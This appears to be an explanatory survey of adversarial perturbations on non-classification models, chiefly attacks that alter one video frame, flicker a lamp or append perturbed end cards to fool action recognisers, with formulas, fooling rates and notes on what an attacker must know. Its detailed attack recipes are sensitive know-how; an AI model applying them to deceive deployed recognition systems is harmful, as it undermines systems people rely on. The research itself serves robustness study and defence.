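# Adversarial and Amicable Perturbations Beyond Image Classification

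## What is an adversarial perturbation, in any task?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a trained machine-learning model, computed to make the model fail. The input may be a photograph, a video clip or a speech recording, and people often cannot tell the altered version from the original. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and most of the evidence on attacks and defences still comes from these models. But the method needs only a model, an input, a correct output and a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, so it can also be applied to other tasks, such as estimating distances or transcribing speech.

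### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f for the model, x for the input and y for the correct output. During training, developers score each output with a loss L(f(x), y), which is small when the output is close to y and large when it is far off, and they adjust the model's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, an array of numbers of the same size as x, that solves this problem:

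maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

*Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula but replaces the bound on each entry with a set Δ of permissible perturbations. This version is more general, since Δ can also describe a sticker or a change to a single video frame.

The number ε is the budget. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8, no value can change by more than 8. Many papers rescale the values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.03. A bound on the largest single change is called an ℓ∞ bound. It stands in for the attacker's real requirement, that the correct answer stays the same. If δ could turn an image of a 3 into an image of a 7, the model would be right to change its answer.

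For a deep network nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, but a straight-line approximation near x makes it easy. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to entry i of the input. Then the loss changes by roughly the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ, and that sum is largest when every entry uses its whole budget in the direction of its own derivative:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes little compute because backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, also computes g. For a linear model the formula is exact. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s before an FGSM step of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale and 99% after it, although people can still read the altered digits.

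A deep network bends away from the straight line as the input moves, so an attacker does better to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is iterative FGSM (I-FGSM). Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, a study of video models, divide the budget by the number of steps N and repeat four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
2. Move every value by ε/N in the direction of the sign of its derivative.
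3. Clip the result to the range from 0 to 255, so that it remains a valid image.
4. Clip the total change from the original to the range from −ε to ε.

Suppose three pixels have values 120, 254 and 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, with derivatives 0.5, 0.002 and −0.03. With ε = 8 and N = 4, each step is 2. The first step gives 122, 256 and 58, and the first clip brings 256 back to 255. The changes of +2, +1 and −2 are well within the budget, so the second clip alters nothing. The first pixel's derivative is 250 times the second's, but the method applies the same step to both because it uses only the derivative's sign. The attacker then computes the gradient again at 122, 255 and 58. If the third pixel's derivative is now positive, the next update moves that pixel back up to 60. FGSM would have gone straight to 128, 255 and 52, taking the third pixel far past the point where darkening it raised the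 loss.

The second clip in this version is only a safeguard, because N steps of ε/N can never add up to more than ε. It is needed in projected gradient descent (PGD), where the attacker chooses any step size, often starts from a random point inside the budget, and projects the result back to the nearest permissible input after each step. A PGD attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. If the sign of the update is reversed, the same loop lowers the loss and helps the model.

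### What changes with the task

The formula does not require a class label. Goodfellow and colleagues define y only as the targets associated with x, and their cost function is the one used to train the network. For a depth estimator, y is a map of distances, and for a speech recogniser it is a transcript. Salman and colleagues took gradients in this way from a model that estimates a drone's position relative to its landing pad as a pair of coordinates.

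The recipe needs a loss that is differentiable with respect to the input. Pixel values and sound samples can change by tiny amounts, but words cannot, so attacks on text need an additional technique. The metric that researchers report need not be differentiable. Word error rate, for example, counts mistakes, so it changes in jumps and gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Researchers therefore usually increase a smooth training loss and then report the damage in the task's own metric.

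| Task | Output | Measure | Effect of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or video classification | One class label | Fooling rate: share of originally correct predictions that become wrong | Rises from 0 |
| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | Overlap of regions: area common to the predicted and true regions, divided by the area they cover together | Falls |
| Object detection | Boxes with labels and confidence scores | Average precision: how many detections are right, averaged over levels of completeness | Falls |
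| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | Depth error: average difference from the true distance | Rises |
| Image reconstruction | An image | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels: closeness to the true image on a logarithmic scale | Falls |
| Speech recognition | A transcript | Word error rate: wrong, missing and added words, divided by the words actually spoken | Rises |
| Control | A series of actions | Reward collected over an episode | Falls |

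These measures have no common unit, so any ranking of tasks by vulnerability is doubtful. A fooling rate counts only inputs whose predicted label changes, whereas a depth error can grow by a few centimetres without any practical effect. To interpret a result fairly, readers need to compare it with the score without an attack and, ideally, with the score under random noise of the same size as the perturbation.

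Adversarial perturbations can still do clear damage outside classification. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested image retrieval, where a model receives a picture of a building and ranks a collection of images by how well each one matches. The tests covered three sizes of one family of vision models, the largest with 300 million parameters, under three attacks at a budget of 3/255. Without a defence, mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect ranking, fell below 1.6% for every model size and attack.

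### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if it causes any wrong output. In a targeted attack, which is usually harder, the attacker chooses a wrong output t and lowers L(f(x + δ), t) instead.

White-box attackers can use the model's weights and gradients. Black-box attackers see only its outputs, so they either compute the perturbation on a substitute model or search by trial and error. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for a different kind of image, one that two classifiers confidently disagree about. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidates at a time and kept adjusting the inputs of an image generator until it found such an image. It used only the classifiers' output probabilities, so an attacker with enough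 queries doesn't need a differentiable loss.

Some perturbations work on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) demonstrated a single, nearly invisible pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most natural images. An adversarial patch also works on many inputs, but it is visible. It can change a small area of the image by any amount and leaves the rest untouched, so an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

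Adversarial training is the standard defence. Developers compute perturbations against the model during training and teach it to give the correct output anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But FGSM is a one-step attack, and a model that resists one-step attacks can still fail against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained networks on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. At a budget of 2/255, the trained network classified 74.72% of the perturbed images correctly. At 8/255, it classified none correctly, although its accuracy on unaltered images was 84.89%.

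Failures of this kind are the reason for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of the nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 had merely made the gradient useless to the attacker, and that adaptive attacks got round all seven. It also cites a later study that broke all thirteen defences it examined. Tests against only off-the-shelf attacks therefore provide very little evidence that a defence works.

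### Transfer and carrying over

The word "transfer" covers three separate findings, each about reusing a perturbation without recomputing it. A perturbation computed for one model may also work on another. One computed for a single video frame may work on a different frame, as Hwang and colleagues tested. A perturbation may also transfer between tasks, such as from image classification to object detection. An attack method carries over to a new task when it works there after the attacker computes a new perturbation with that task's loss. This is a weaker claim than transfer between tasks, and evidence for it does not show that any single perturbation would work in both.

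Adversarial perturbations transfer between models, but unevenly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed perturbations for several small digit classifiers and tested the perturbed images on the others. Images that always fooled a network with 200 units per layer caused an error rate of 20.3% in one with 100 units per layer. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the perturbations clearly depended on something the two networks share, but an attacker relying on transfer here would have failed most of the time.

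### From the first reports to the present state of image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues named "adversarial examples" in 2013. They reversed the problem in the formula above by searching for the smallest change that makes the network output a chosen label, and solved it approximately with a general-purpose optimiser. In their best-known illustration, a network labels several quite different pictures "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. A year later, FGSM replaced the slow optimiser with a single gradient computation, which made adversarial training practical. Using FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues altered each value in a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, which changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time. Other researchers soon extended FGSM to many steps, and PGD became the usual method both for attacking models and for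 training them to resist attacks.

More than a decade later, the problem remains open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In their study, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% for a budget of 8/255.

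Adversarial training improves on that considerably. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines all 186 of its models. The best one on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at half that budget, 4/255. On clean images, the ImageNet models are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinarily trained models of the same architecture.

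The leaderboard has no model newer than 2024, and its best figure is not the highest on record. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) beat the previous ImageNet record for ℓ∞ perturbations by 11.4 points with a much larger network and a web-scale dataset. They report 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy after training on more than five billion image samples, so the network still misclassifies nearly three in ten perturbed images. Scale evidently helps adversarial training, though it does not protect an undefended model, and few laboratories have the resources to repeat this training.

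All such figures are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because an untried attack might find perturbations that known attacks miss. Even known attacks give different results. One of the defended ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used has 46.5% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The figures also hold only for the kind of perturbation tested. Training against small ℓ∞ changes does not reliably protect against other kinds, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that defences with a mathematical guarantee typically do not cover every change too small for a person to notice.

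## How can altering one frame make a model misread a whole video?

An action recogniser is a model that names what people are doing in a short video, such as peeling apples or riding a horse. Its input is a series of still images, called frames, and an attacker can perturb all of them or just one. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues found that perturbing one frame made three of the best recognisers of the time mislabel most of the clips they had previously labelled correctly. At 25 or 30 frames per second, the altered frame is on screen for 40 or 33 milliseconds.

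### The experiment

The videos came from Kinetics-400, a large collection sorted into 400 classes of human action. Hwang and colleagues randomly chose ten videos from each class in the test set, 4,000 in all, and attacked 32-frame clips.

The targets were three convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, and at each position a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and sums the results. Image classifiers move these filters across the height and width of a picture, and these video models also extend them over several frames, which lets the network respond to motion. I3D stretches an image classifier's filters in time. SlowFast runs two networks side by side, one on all 32 frames and one on every fourth frame. ir-CSN splits the filter computation into parts that need less computation and has about three times as many layers as the other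 two. All three came pretrained from the open-source library MMAction2, whose catalogue, *Action Recognition Models*, lists input frames of 224 by 224 pixels for I3D and ir-CSN.

To attack frame i, Hwang and colleagues ran I-FGSM but changed only that frame's pixels at each step. The loss J still depends on the whole clip X and its correct label y. They tried 30, 50 and 100 steps and found 30 sufficient. They attacked each of the 32 positions in turn and reported the fooling rate at each model's weakest position. Perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

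| Model | Frame altered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Earlier sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31st | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 29th | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 1st | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

The last column shows results for an attack by Wei and colleagues that perturbs a few frames. They designed it for recognisers with a memory that carries information from frame to frame, which these three models lack. The one-frame attack does better in every case except on ir-CSN at the smallest budget. But Hwang and colleagues do not give the size of the sparse perturbations, so the comparison may not be fair.

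A better comparison is the same I-FGSM attack on the whole clip. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) perturbed every frame at ε = 4 and fooled I3D on 99.7% of clips, SlowFast on 97.7% and ir-CSN on 91.7%. They used 1,900 clips that all their models had classified correctly, so the samples differ somewhat. Even so, attacking one frame at the same ε comes within 5 to 13 percentage points of those rates, so perturbing the other 31 frames adds fairly little.

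### Why one frame can be enough

The result is less surprising given the straight-line approximation behind FGSM, in which the rise in the loss grows with both ε and the number of values the attacker may alter. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, as many as a typical image classifier takes as its whole input. If the derivatives were equally large in every frame, altering one frame of 32 by ε would raise the loss as much as altering all of them by ε/32. At ε = 16, that is half a unit per value across the whole clip, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed an image network's label by altering values by about one unit. The estimate is crude, since derivatives differ between frames and the network is not linear, but it shows how altering a single frame could be enough to mislead a model.

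The models also depend heavily on what individual frames look like. In their shuffling study, Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of a clip with copies of one frame, so that nothing moved. The recognisers still named the action correctly in 62 to 69% of the clips. A horse and rider in front of a farm building suggest riding even in a still image. Since one frame can give a model this much correct evidence, an altered frame can presumably give it strong false evidence, although the study did not test this directly.

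### Why some frames are weaker than others

Hwang and colleagues plotted the fooling rate against the position of the altered frame and found peaks every four frames for both I3D and SlowFast. I3D's peaks ran from frame 3 to frame 31, and SlowFast's from frame 1 to frame 29. The peaks stayed in the same places at every perturbation budget.

For I3D, the first two layers explain the pattern. The filters in the first layer cover five frames and advance two frames at a time (a stride of 2). The second is a pooling layer, which usually keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. This one also has a stride of 2 but covers only one position in time, so it discards every second output along the time axis. Together, the two layers reduce 32 frames to eight outputs.

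Suppose the network adds two blank frames at each end of the clip, the usual padding for a five-frame filter. If the eight surviving outputs are numbered k = 0 to 7, output k covers frames 4k − 1 to 4k + 3. The first output therefore covers two blanks and frames 1 to 3, and the second covers frames 3 to 7. The last frame each output covers is frame 4k + 3, and these frames are exactly the eight weak positions. Hwang and colleagues do not state the padding, but no other plausible value reproduces the positions they observed.

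The last frame matters because the filter weights are lopsided. Their average magnitudes, from the first frame under the filter to the fifth, are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The fifth frame has 0.10 of a total of 0.17, or 59%. A pixel's effect on the loss passes through these weights, so a heavier weight tends to mean a larger derivative and more damage for the same ε. Adding up the weights that apply to each frame gives the following totals:

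| Frames | Place under the filter | Summed average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, ..., 29 | Third | 0.02 |
| 2, 6, ..., 30 | Fourth | 0.03 |
| 3, 7, ..., 27 | Fifth, and first in the next output | 0.11 |
| 31 | Fifth | 0.10 |
| 4, 8, ..., 28 | Second | 0.01 |
| 32 | None | 0 |

On this arithmetic frame 32 reaches none of the surviving outputs, so altering it should have no effect on I3D at all.

The explanation is simpler for SlowFast, whose two pathways sample frames differently. The fast pathway takes all 32 frames with a stride of 1, so no position matters more than another there. The slow pathway takes only frames 1, 5, ..., 29. A perturbation in one of those eight frames enters both pathways, whereas a perturbation in any other frame enters only the fast one and often fails.

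ir-CSN shows no such pattern because its first filter layer and first pooling layer both have a stride of 1, so neither skips any frames. Its fooling rates vary little from frame to frame, apart from a rise towards both ends of the clip. Hwang and colleagues attribute that rise to the padding, which surrounds the outer frames with blanks and so makes a perturbation there stand out. The same effect may explain why frame 31 was the weakest in I3D and frame 29 in SlowFast. Each is the last of its series, and the strides alone give no reason for it to be weaker than the other seven.

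If structure produces these patterns, they should also appear with perturbations computed without gradients. Hwang and colleagues added uniform random noise between −64 and 64 to one frame at a time, and the same positions stood out. A hundred randomly chosen clips were enough to find each model's weakest frame. The attack's success depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. The noise could change a value by 32 times as much as the ε = 2 perturbation, but it fooled the models on at most about 12% of clips at any position, while the perturbation fooled them on 60 to 83%.

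Hwang and colleagues conclude from these results that the shortcuts that make video models efficient, such as strides and pooling, cause the vulnerability. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the strides explain which frame an attacker should choose in I3D and SlowFast. The strides do not explain why one frame is enough, because ir-CSN treats its frames evenly in the early layers, yet altering even its least vulnerable frame at ε = 16 fools it on 75.4% of clips. ir-CSN is also a much deeper network, so comparing the three models does not isolate the effect of the strides. Training one architecture with and without the early strides would show how much they contribute.

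### An independent test

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, also attacked single frames, with different models and methods. They used 200 videos at a time, each cut to 40 frames, from UCF101 and HMDB51, two smaller action collections. Besides adding noise, their attack could warp the frame slightly, as a shaking camera would. It picked the frame by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. Their targets were a version of I3D, an image network (Inception-v3), and a combination of an image network with an LSTM, a component that takes frames in order and keeps a memory of them. The fooling rates on UCF101 were as follows:

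| Model | Noise on first frame | Noise and warping on first frame | Noise and warping on chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 10% | 48% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 42% | 69% | 70% |
| Image network with LSTM | 53% | 56% | 57% |

For I3D, the choice of frame determined whether the attack fooled half the clips or nearly all of them. A brute-force search over every frame gave the same fooling rate as the optimiser but took more than four times as long. For the LSTM model, the choice hardly mattered, and the search tended to pick early frames. Mu and colleagues confirm that some frames are much weaker than others in I3D, but they do not report the regular four-frame spacing for this model, so their results do not confirm the stride explanation.

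These rates are not directly comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, because Mu and colleagues limited the number of optimisation steps and set no fixed limit on how much each pixel could change. Success also depends heavily on how much visible change is allowed. In a separate test on I3D, Mu and colleagues required the altered video to score at least 0.96 for structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, and the attack succeeded on 96% of clips. With a threshold of 0.98, it succeeded on only 35%.

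### Do viewers notice?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether people could see the altered frame. The test used fifteen viewers and 48 attacked videos, made from four source videos at four budgets for three models. Each viewer watched the original and attacked versions for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen in between, then reported whether they noticed a difference. Some trials showed the original twice to measure how often viewers reported a difference that wasn't there. The viewers also compared the altered frame with its original as still images, for two seconds each.

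Viewers easily spotted the altered frames as still images at the larger perturbation budgets. In two examples at ε = 16, 87% and 93% of viewers noticed the change in the still image, but 0% and 7% noticed it in the video. Across all the videos, viewers reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical originals. But they easily noticed a flickering attack, which shifts the colour of every frame.

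This is good evidence that the change is hard to see at normal speed, but it has limits. Viewers reported a difference less often for attacked videos than for identical ones, so some of their answers must have been guesses, and a test with fifteen people could easily miss a small ability to spot the altered frame. The test also used only four source videos. The result does not cover anyone who pauses the video or steps through it frame by frame, and the largest budget tested was 16, below those of the reusable perturbations described next.

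### Reusing one perturbation

An attacker who must compute a new perturbation for every clip needs the clip in advance. Hwang and colleagues therefore tested how far a perturbation can be reused, beginning with transfer between frames. Perturbations transferred well between the weak positions in I3D and SlowFast, and between neighbouring frames in ir-CSN. They did not transfer well between neighbouring frames in SlowFast, because a neighbour of a weak frame never enters the slow pathway. *Just One Moment* reports relatively high transfer between neighbours in I3D, but the same group's shuffling study counts I3D among the models where it is low.

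The shuffling study shows how much the altered frame's position can matter. The researchers computed a one-frame attack for each clip in its original order, then rebuilt the attacked clip ten times from randomly reordered pieces and averaged the model's predictions. Reordering raised I3D's accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 97.7%, SlowFast's from 3.3% to 95.4%, and ir-CSN's from 9.9% to 86.5%. A fourth model, X3D, which takes only 16 frames, was just as vulnerable to the attack, but reordering raised its accuracy only from 1.7% to 48.3%. Hwang and colleagues report that perturbations transfer well between nearby frames in X3D, so the altered frame often still fools the model after it is moved.

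Next came transfer between videos, with a universal one-frame pattern. To compute it, Hwang and colleagues replaced the gradient for one clip with the average over K clips:

G = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ ∇J(Xₖ, yₖ), with the gradient taken for the pixels of frame i in clip k

The inner sum runs over the frame positions chosen for training. I-FGSM then takes 100 steps with G as its gradient. The experiments used between 100 and 1,500 clips to compute the pattern and a separate 1,000 to test it.

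A pattern trained on the weakest frame of 1,500 clips at ε = 32 fooled each of the three models on more than 80% of the new clips. Training on all eight weak positions of I3D and SlowFast worked better and needed fewer videos. With 500 clips, the pattern fooled both models on more than 90% of new clips at every budget tested, and with 200 clips it still did so at ε = 48 and 64. At test time, the pattern was added to only one frame. However, it is more visible at these budgets, which are two to four times the largest in the viewer test. At ε = 64, a pixel value can change by a quarter of its full range.

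### When the attacker does not know the timing

In live recognition, a system repeatedly takes the latest 32 frames from a stream. The attacker does not know where each clip will start and so cannot tell which frames will fall on weak positions. Because those positions recur every four frames in I3D and SlowFast, Hwang and colleagues added the universal pattern to four frames in every 32, choosing frame numbers that leave different remainders when divided by 4. At least one of these frames then falls on a weak position wherever the clip starts. For example, the attacker can use frames 1, 10, 19 and 24, whose remainders are 1, 2, 3 and 0, and repeat the choice in each block of 32.

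If the recogniser takes frames 6 to 37, the altered frames it receives are 10, 19, 24 and 33, which become positions 5, 14, 19 and 28 in the clip. Position 19 is weak in I3D, and position 5 is weak in SlowFast. Wherever the clip starts, exactly one altered frame falls on a weak position of each model. With a pattern computed from 1,000 videos, the fooling rate exceeded 70% for both models at every budget from 32 to 64. This attack alters an eighth of the frames rather than just one, and it has not been tested with viewers at these budgets.

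### What the attacker has to know

The attacker first needs to know how the recogniser samples the video. According to MMAction2's *Tutorial 1*, the library's labels give the clip length, the interval between frames and the number of clips. The I3D and ir-CSN models have the label 32x2x1, so they take every second frame. A perturbation in a skipped frame never reaches the model in that clip. The attacker must also know where the clip starts in order to hit a weak position in I3D or SlowFast, though this matters less for ir-CSN.

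The timing-independent attack has a similar weakness. If the attacker alters four of every 32 frames in the raw video but the recogniser takes only every second frame, the altered frames miss the weak positions for half of all starting points. An attacker who knows the interval can fix this by altering eight frames in every 64, chosen so that their position numbers leave eight different remainders when divided by 8. This keeps the share of altered frames at one in eight. For this version of the attack, the attacker therefore needs to know the sampling interval but not the starting point.

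Averaging over several clips is a more serious obstacle. *Just One Moment* reports fooling rates for 32-frame clips, but developers usually score longer videos by combining the results from several clips. The MMAction2 documentation from nearer the time of the attack describes testing I3D on ten clips, each cropped in three ways, with a command that averages the class probabilities. The ten clips contain 320 frames, about as many as a ten-second Kinetics video, so each frame appears in only about one clip on average.

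Suppose the altered frame falls at a weak position in one of ten clips and makes the model give a wrong label a probability of 1 for that clip. Let m be the average lead of the correct label over that wrong label in the nine clean clips. The average prediction changes only if 9m is less than 1, which means a lead below about 0.11. One altered frame would therefore fail on a video that the model recognises confidently. If the frame falls in two of the ten clips, the threshold rises to 0.25. An attacker could respond by altering one frame in each clip, ten frames at most, or by using the timing-independent version, which places altered frames in every clip. These are calculations, and there appears to be no published test of a one-frame attack against averaged predictions. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on video classifiers, warns that frame sampling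 and the way clips are combined can affect reported robustness as much as the model does.

The attacker also needs the model's weights to compute the perturbation, although random noise and the model's outputs are enough to find the weakest frame. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack that trains one program to select frames and another to select small regions within them, using only the target's responses. One variant fooled TSN, an older recogniser, on 98% of HMDB51 videos after an average of 238 queries. This shows that an attacker can find sensitive frames without the weights, but not whether altering one frame would be enough, because the attack could alter several.

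An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model, but results are mixed. Mu and colleagues altered seven frames and tested whether the attack transferred between I3D and four other models. The fooling rates were 9 to 14% in one direction and 38 to 64% in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which rates belong to which direction. Even an attacker who has the model's weights needs the altered frame to still work when it reaches the model. Mu and colleagues found that frames perturbed with noise alone may stop working after ordinary video compression, while their warped frames still worked after short-video compression. An attacker who can insert a frame just before the video enters the model avoids this problem, but someone uploading a file to a website may not.

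### Newer models

The recognisers in these experiments are convolutional or older designs, but many of the strongest video models are now transformers. A transformer divides the clip into patches, and each layer combines information from patches across the clip according to learned measures of relevance. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a one-frame result on a video transformer. *VCR-Bench* covers 30 models, including many transformers, and 14 attacks, none of which alters only one frame.

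Transformers are vulnerable to larger perturbations. Plinskiy and colleagues tested 100 Kinetics videos, with a budget of 8/255 for white-box attacks. Averaged over the attacks, TimeSformer's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 25.5%, Video Swin's from 74.8% to 28.4%, and VideoMAEv2's from 84.1% to 28.6%. They conclude that how a model combines evidence from different frames matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. *SVASTIN* (2024) comes closer to the one-frame case, with a sparse attack that made the transformer MViT give a chosen wrong label for every Kinetics-400 video tested, although a sparse attack may alter more than one frame.

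Perturbations computed on convolutional networks are of little use against transformers. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) reports tests in which one attack fooled the convolutional network it was computed on 99% of the time, four other convolutional networks 66 to 97% of the time, and four transformers only 3.5 to 10.75% of the time. To make a transformer misread a video by altering one frame, an attacker would almost certainly have to compute the perturbation on a transformer, perhaps the one under attack.

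If the stride explanation is right, Video Swin and VideoMAE should not show I3D's strong four-frame pattern of weak frames, because they first cut the clip into blocks two frames deep without discarding any. Uneven weights within a block could still make one frame of each pair weaker, and the noise test would reveal this with little compute. ir-CSN is a reason not to expect too much from treating frames evenly.

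The usual scoring procedure would both help and hinder an attacker. The MMAction2 library scores the small version of MViTv2, a later MViT, on five clips, each made of 16 frames sampled four frames apart. Another library, PySlowFast, also uses five clips for the original MViT, but ten for SlowFast. With five clips, one successful attack counts for a fifth of the average, and the lead it can overturn rises from 0.11 to 0.25. But the five clips contain at most 80 of the roughly 300 frames in a ten-second video, so an attacker who picked a frame without knowing the sampling would miss all of them about three times in four.

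## What other perturbations fool video models, and what defends against them?

The one-frame attack is hard to see because the altered frame is on screen only briefly. Other attacks on action recognisers exploit the memory of a recurrent network, ordinary changes in lighting, the end cards that viewers ignore, or the similarity between video models and image models. Researchers have tested far fewer defences than attacks, and the best-known defence made for video gave almost no protection in a 2026 benchmark.

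### Perturbations that spread through memory

*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) presents the sparse attack that *Just One Moment* used for comparison. The attack targets models that combine an image network, which turns each frame into a list of features, with a recurrent network such as an LSTM. A perturbation in an early frame changes the recurrent network's memory, which changes the output for later frames that the attacker did not perturb.

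The attacker can therefore alter only a few frames. To find a perturbation of this kind, Wei and colleagues minimise

λ Σₜ ‖Eₜ‖₂ − L(f(X + E), y)

Here Eₜ is the perturbation in frame t, ‖Eₜ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. The penalty is the same for a perturbation of size 4 in one frame as for one of size 1 in each of four frames. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the whole clip would be 4 in the first case and only 2 in the second, which favours spreading the change across frames. With the sum over frames, spreading the change doesn't reduce the penalty, so the optimiser leaves a frame unchanged if perturbing it would do too little damage.

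The tests used 40-frame clips from UCF101 and gave the attacker full access to the model. Altering the first eight frames fooled the recogniser every time, altering the first four fooled it on 91.8% of clips, and altering only the first fooled it on 59.7%. The size of the changes had no fixed limit, and the average change per pixel was about 28 times as large with one altered frame as with all 40. In one of four examples with eight altered frames, the effect faded and the model labelled the last four frames of the clip correctly again.

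To test the role of memory, Wei and colleagues replaced the recurrent part of the model with other designs and perturbed the first 20 frames. The attack fooled two designs with long memories, LSTM and GRU, on every clip. It fooled a simpler recurrent network on 95.2% of clips and a version that averages the frames on 87.3%. Memory seems to help the attack, but with half the frames altered, the attack usually succeeds without it. A universal perturbation fooled the recogniser on 95.2% of new videos.

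### Flickering light

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and changes the offset from frame to frame, so the video flickers. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses 270 numbers, three per frame, whereas an ordinary perturbation of the same clip has about 13.5 million.

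The optimiser penalises both the size of the offsets and abrupt changes between frames, but these aims conflict. For a juggling video, minimising size gave an average offset of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. Minimising abruptness instead raised the average offset to 7.45% and lowered the average change to 2.20%. Pony and colleagues found this larger but smoother flicker harder to notice.

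Flicker can fool a version of I3D on Kinetics-400 when the attacker has full access to the model's weights. Flicker computed separately for each video fooled the model every time, with an average offset of 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. A single universal pattern fooled it on 93% of videos but needed an average offset of about 40. A version of that pattern that works from any starting point reached 83.1%. Part of the universal pattern's success comes from the strength of the flicker alone, because a random pattern that jumped between the two extreme values, with the same maximum offset, fooled I3D on 48% of videos.

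Since the perturbation is uniform across the frame, a lamp can produce it. Pony and colleagues set a colour LED bulb to about half brightness, so its brightness could rise or fall, and sent it the pattern over Wi-Fi while a camera filmed the room at 25 frames per second. I3D classified the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video. In one example, it labelled a person ironing as drawing once it had received enough flickering frames. The attacker needed a clean recording of a similar scene to compute that pattern. A universal pattern needs no recording, but people in the room can see it. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but its reliability is unknown without a fooling rate for the bulb.

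Probably only the weakest flicker patterns are hard to notice. Pony and colleagues describe the digital flicker as practically unnoticeable, but viewers in *Just One Moment* easily spotted a flickering attack.

### Adversarial end cards

Many online videos end with a "thanks for watching" card. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added such cards to clips and perturbed only the cards. In their main example, the model correctly labeled a clip as bench press when the card was plain, but labeled it as surfing when the card was perturbed.

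With white-box access and two adversarial frames in a 28-frame clip, the attack fooled six recognisers on 95 to 100% of clips from UCF101 and HMDB51. The perturbations were also smaller than those needed on the original frames, averaging 0.05 instead of 0.22 for one version of I3D on UCF101. That comparison doesn't count the card itself, which is fully visible and works only because viewers expect it.

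A universal card fooled four of the six models on more than 96% of new UCF101 videos, but the other two on only 69.3% and 47.1%. Chen and colleagues also claim that their perturbations transfer strongly between models, but their results hardly support this. They computed a card on five models and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The fooling rates on the omitted models were 2%, 6%, 21%, 40%, 59% and 78%. Perturbing the original frames did worse, with rates that never exceeded 36%.

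The card must also be in the clips the model processes. If a recogniser averages ten clips from a long video, a short card at the end affects at most one or two of them, and the calculation for the one-frame attack applies too. An uploader could respond by showing the card for longer.

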